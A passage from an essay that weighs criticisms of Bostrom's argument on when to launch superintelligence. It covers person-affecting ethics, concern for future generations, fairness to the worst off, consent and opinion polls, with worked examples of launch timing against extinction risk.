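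He also pointed out that his earlier papers worked out the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments behave, and that philosophers often explore a position without endorsing it. His critic replied that he had argued for his moral assumptions in those papers but hardly examines them in the new one. The critic also objected that some of the paper's conclusions are unconditional, such as the claim that surgery is the right analogy for superintelligence. The critic compared the exercise to asking what someone should do if they wanted to live and didn't mind killing other people.

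This comparison is unfair to the person-affecting view, which counts every living person equally. As another reader pointed out, many committed altruists hold such a view because they doubt that creating new happy people helps anyone while existing people are suffering. But the critic is right about the unconditional statements. Jan Kulveit expected people to quote the calculations as a general argument for speed and retreat to the narrow assumptions when challenged. Bostrom called this plausible and said he had no comparative advantage at staying on message.

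### What people want besides more years

Even if only existing people count, what they want should count too, and many of them want humanity to survive. Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis is almost entirely about people's own well-being. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but only for those already alive, so his analysis leaves out Haggstrom's own concern for future generations. Haggstrom suspects that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would not accept even 1% and would find the question absurd.

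A defender could say that such people are confused about their own interests, and that a launch would give them what they would want if they thought it through. Haggstrom calls this paternalism. He rejects exposing people to a 95% chance of death for their own good, though he doesn't reject all paternalism.

Bostrom thinks the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk. That reply is weak, because people now alive have this wish and the paper is about what is good for them. By the earlier calculations, though, counting the wish makes the optimal delay much longer only if people would regard extinction as worse than their own death by the equivalent of centuries of life.

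Other preferences conflict with the model. One commenter noted that many people, religious or not, are deeply suspicious of attempts to defeat death and might dislike the new world almost as much as the end of humanity. The commenter asked whether the calculation should use the preferences of people who welcome such changes or of the many who don't. Kulveit mentioned people who want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that AI could help by explaining the world better, and that most people already use devices and institutions they don't understand. This may reassure someone who wants explanations, but not someone who would rather the world stayed roughly as it is.

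### Would it be right to kill most people so that the rest could live longer?

A LessWrong reader thought that Bostrom undermined his own argument by saying in a footnote that the extinction risk could stand for the expected share of the population killed at launch. Suppose a superintelligence could give 3% of people 1,400 more years each, but only by killing the other 97%. The roughly 240 million survivors would have 336 billion years of life in total, compared with 320 billion if all eight billion people lived out their expected remaining 40 years. Under the go/no-go model, the deal is therefore worth taking, though nearly everyone would find it monstrous.

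The reader then argued that Bostrom's gamble is worse, because the 3% who survived the massacre could have descendants. A lottery could choose the survivors so that everyone faces the same risk, as in the gamble, and it could choose whole groups of relatives and friends to avoid splitting up families. With either change, the deal still kills 97% of people, and anyone who cares at all about posterity should still prefer it to the gamble.

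The later models give less extreme results, but the same argument applies. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%. By the footnote's reasoning, launching then is just as good as killing almost a third of the people then alive so that the others can live for centuries.

Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the consequences are the same. He also said that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians care about.

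The distinction between killing people and exposing them to risk is reasonable. Governments build roads knowing that some strangers will die on them, but they may not kill a few strangers to pay for a road. Using this distinction means accepting that things other than years of life matter, so a calculation of years can't by itself show that the launch is permissible. It is also doubtful that launching a superintelligence counts as letting something happen, since somebody has to decide to switch it on. The point about equality helps even less, because the gamble makes outcomes more equal only in the sense that everyone would be dead.

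### A little concern for future generations

Someone who rejects the impersonal view may still be willing to give up something for posterity. The reader who reprogrammed Bostrom's timing model recalculated every case in Bostrom's main table, supposing that people would sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch for the average person comes after eight months and gives them 1,120 expected years of life. Giving up a tenth leaves 1,008 years and lets them wait 11 years. Every launch in the table, including those that had been immediate, came at least four years later, and many came 10 to 20 years later. With a sacrifice of half their life expectancy, every launch came at least 28 years later.

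The table applies the reader's method to several starting risks, with the risk falling by a tenth each year. Each cell gives the wait and the extinction risk at launch.

| Risk today | Best for the average person | Giving up a tenth of life expectancy | Giving up half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none, 5% | 5 years, 3% | 31 years, 0.2% |
| 20% | 8 months, 19% | 11 years, 6% | 38 years, 0.4% |
| 50% | 9 years, 19% | 20 years, 6% | 47 years, 0.3% |
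| 80% | 14 years, 19% | 24 years, 6% | 52 years, 0.3% |

For the three higher starting risks, giving up the first tenth of life expectancy cuts the risk at launch by two-thirds. Reducing it from 6% to well under 1% requires giving up another 40%. A modest concern for posterity therefore justifies waiting much longer, but not until the danger has almost gone. If safety work achieves nothing, the sacrifice is pointless, as the reader noted.

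The averages don't show how the sacrifice is divided between old and young. With a 20% risk today, launching now would give the man in his late eighties an 80% chance of reaching the long life, and waiting 11 years would cut his chance to about 15%. The same wait would raise a thirty-year-old's chance from 80% to about 93%. So the young person gives up nothing by waiting, and the old make almost all of the sacrifice needed to protect future generations.

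### If every generation took the gamble

Another LessWrong discussion considered people who would slow AI only if each year of delay reduced the extinction risk by more than one percentage point. That threshold is roughly right for someone who cares only about people alive today, because a little under 1% of them die each year. A critic objected that a society that always followed this rule would probably destroy itself. If it accepted a 1% extinction risk every year, its chance of surviving a century would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

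The rule would also have been much more dangerous in the past. In a pre-industrial society where about 3% of people died each year, it would have allowed a 3% extinction risk every year. At that rate, humanity would have had about a 5% chance of surviving a century.

One reply was that nobody would have to keep gambling, because once superintelligence had ended ageing, the survivors would have no similar trade left to make. If this is right, the 63% doesn't apply to a single launch. But that depends on the facts, and the simple model doesn't limit how many gambles a person would accept. If a second technology could double the 1,400 years, someone who counted every year equally would accept a 50% extinction risk for it, and again for the next doubling. After ten such gambles, the chance that anyone was left would be about one in a thousand. Someone with a 3% discount rate would accept a risk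 of only about 1% for the second gamble, since their life would already have nearly all the discounted value that extra years could give it.

### Does fairness to the worst off favour speed?

Many economists and philosophers accept prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, since the poor, the sick and the old have the most to gain from one. He says that people in poor countries, though younger on average, have a shorter remaining life expectancy than people in rich countries.

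Suppose half the population has 20 years left and half has 60, the extinction risk from AI starts at 50%, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If both groups count equally, the best time to launch is after 7.7 years, when the risk is 22%. If the people with 20 years left count double, the best wait falls to 6.3 years and the risk at launch rises to 26%. Giving them more weight shortens the wait, as Bostrom says, but only modestly.

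The answer also depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom considers judging people by the years they have left, which favours the old, or by the years they have already had, which favours the young. He rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. Bostrom doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived fewer years. He finds it more plausible to judge people by their total lifespan, which is the same for both.

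He argues that total lifespan also favours the old in rich countries, because young people will benefit from decades of medical progress and people now around 80 will have the shortest lives. This is doubtful, because an eighty-year-old with nine years left will live to 89 on average, while a thirty-year-old with 50 years left will live to 80 unless medicine improves. Life expectancy in the best-off regions of western Europe has been rising by about one and a half to two and a half months a year. At that rate it would rise by six to ten years over the next 50, roughly closing the gap, so it is unclear which of them will have the shorter life.

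A bigger weakness is that Bostrom decides who is worse off by what would happen without a launch. But a failed launch would create a new group of badly off people, including every child it killed. Suppose that, in the same example, the people with 20 years left are aged 60 and those with 60 years left are aged 20. If society values each life by the logarithm of its final length, so that an extra year matters most to those who die young, the best wait becomes 8.8 years, a year longer than with no priority. Priority to the worse off can therefore favour either speed or delay.

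### Who has to agree?

Haggstrom thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He says he also insisted on informed consent in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he thinks might be going too far. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

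When Kulveit asked who should decide, Bostrom said that the outcome will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. That may be realistic, but it is no reason to stop asking for a legitimate process.

A majority vote is much weaker than the consent a surgeon needs. If 60% of people agreed to the launch, the other 40%, more than three billion people, would face the same risk against their will. Governments impose some risks on minorities, for example by building nuclear power stations, but they don't normally put everyone's life at stake. People who lose a vote can also usually try to reverse it later. Young children couldn't vote, nor could the future people whose existence depended on the result.

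Defenders of an early launch can also ask who consented to the delay. About 62 million people die each year, and many of them might prefer the gamble. Ordinarily, people don't need anyone's permission to refrain from doing something dangerous, so the burden of justification falls on those who want to launch. But a worldwide ban would require governments to force people to stop, including some who were trying to save their own lives.

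A vote would probably lead to a long wait even if every voter were selfish. If each adult voted for the date that suited them best, the result should be close to the choice of the median adult, who is a little over forty. By the earlier calculation, a person of that age would want to wait 18 or 19 years for the risk to fall from 50% to about 7%. Voters in poor countries might choose an earlier date, since their death rates are higher and they have more to gain from a better life.

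Informed consent also requires people to understand the risk. Many cancer patients misjudge their chances even when their doctors know the odds well. With AI, the experts themselves disagree, and their estimates of the risk range from about 5% to 70%. A vote could show what people wanted, but they would be voting without knowing the odds.

### What people say when asked

Opinion polls are a poor substitute for consent, but they give some idea of how a vote might go. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked about 2,000 American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. *Living to 120 and Beyond*, its report on the poll, found that 56% said they would not and 38% said they would, although 68% thought that most other people would. If those answers reflect settled preferences, the main benefit in Bostrom's model appeals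 to a minority. But the question was about living to 120, which people may have pictured as decades of frailty, and the poll is more than a decade old.

More recent polls suggest that Americans want caution with AI. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to lead in AI, surveyed more than 3,000 adults. 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. Those rules could cover dangers far more ordinary than extinction.

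In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 American adults more directly about superhuman AI. It reported that 64% thought it should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute's position is a reason for some caution about the wording, though the Gallup result is consistent with its findings.

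None of these polls asked people to weigh a longer life against the risk of extinction. Pew asked about a longer life without any extinction risk, and the AI polls asked about safety without offering a cure for ageing. The 30% threshold that Coleman and colleagues found is based on ranking extinction against other public problems, so it doesn't show what risk people would take with their own families. A better poll would ask old and young people in many countries to choose between waiting and accepting a stated extinction risk for a stated chance of a much longer healthy life. Even then, their answers might change considerably if the choice were real.
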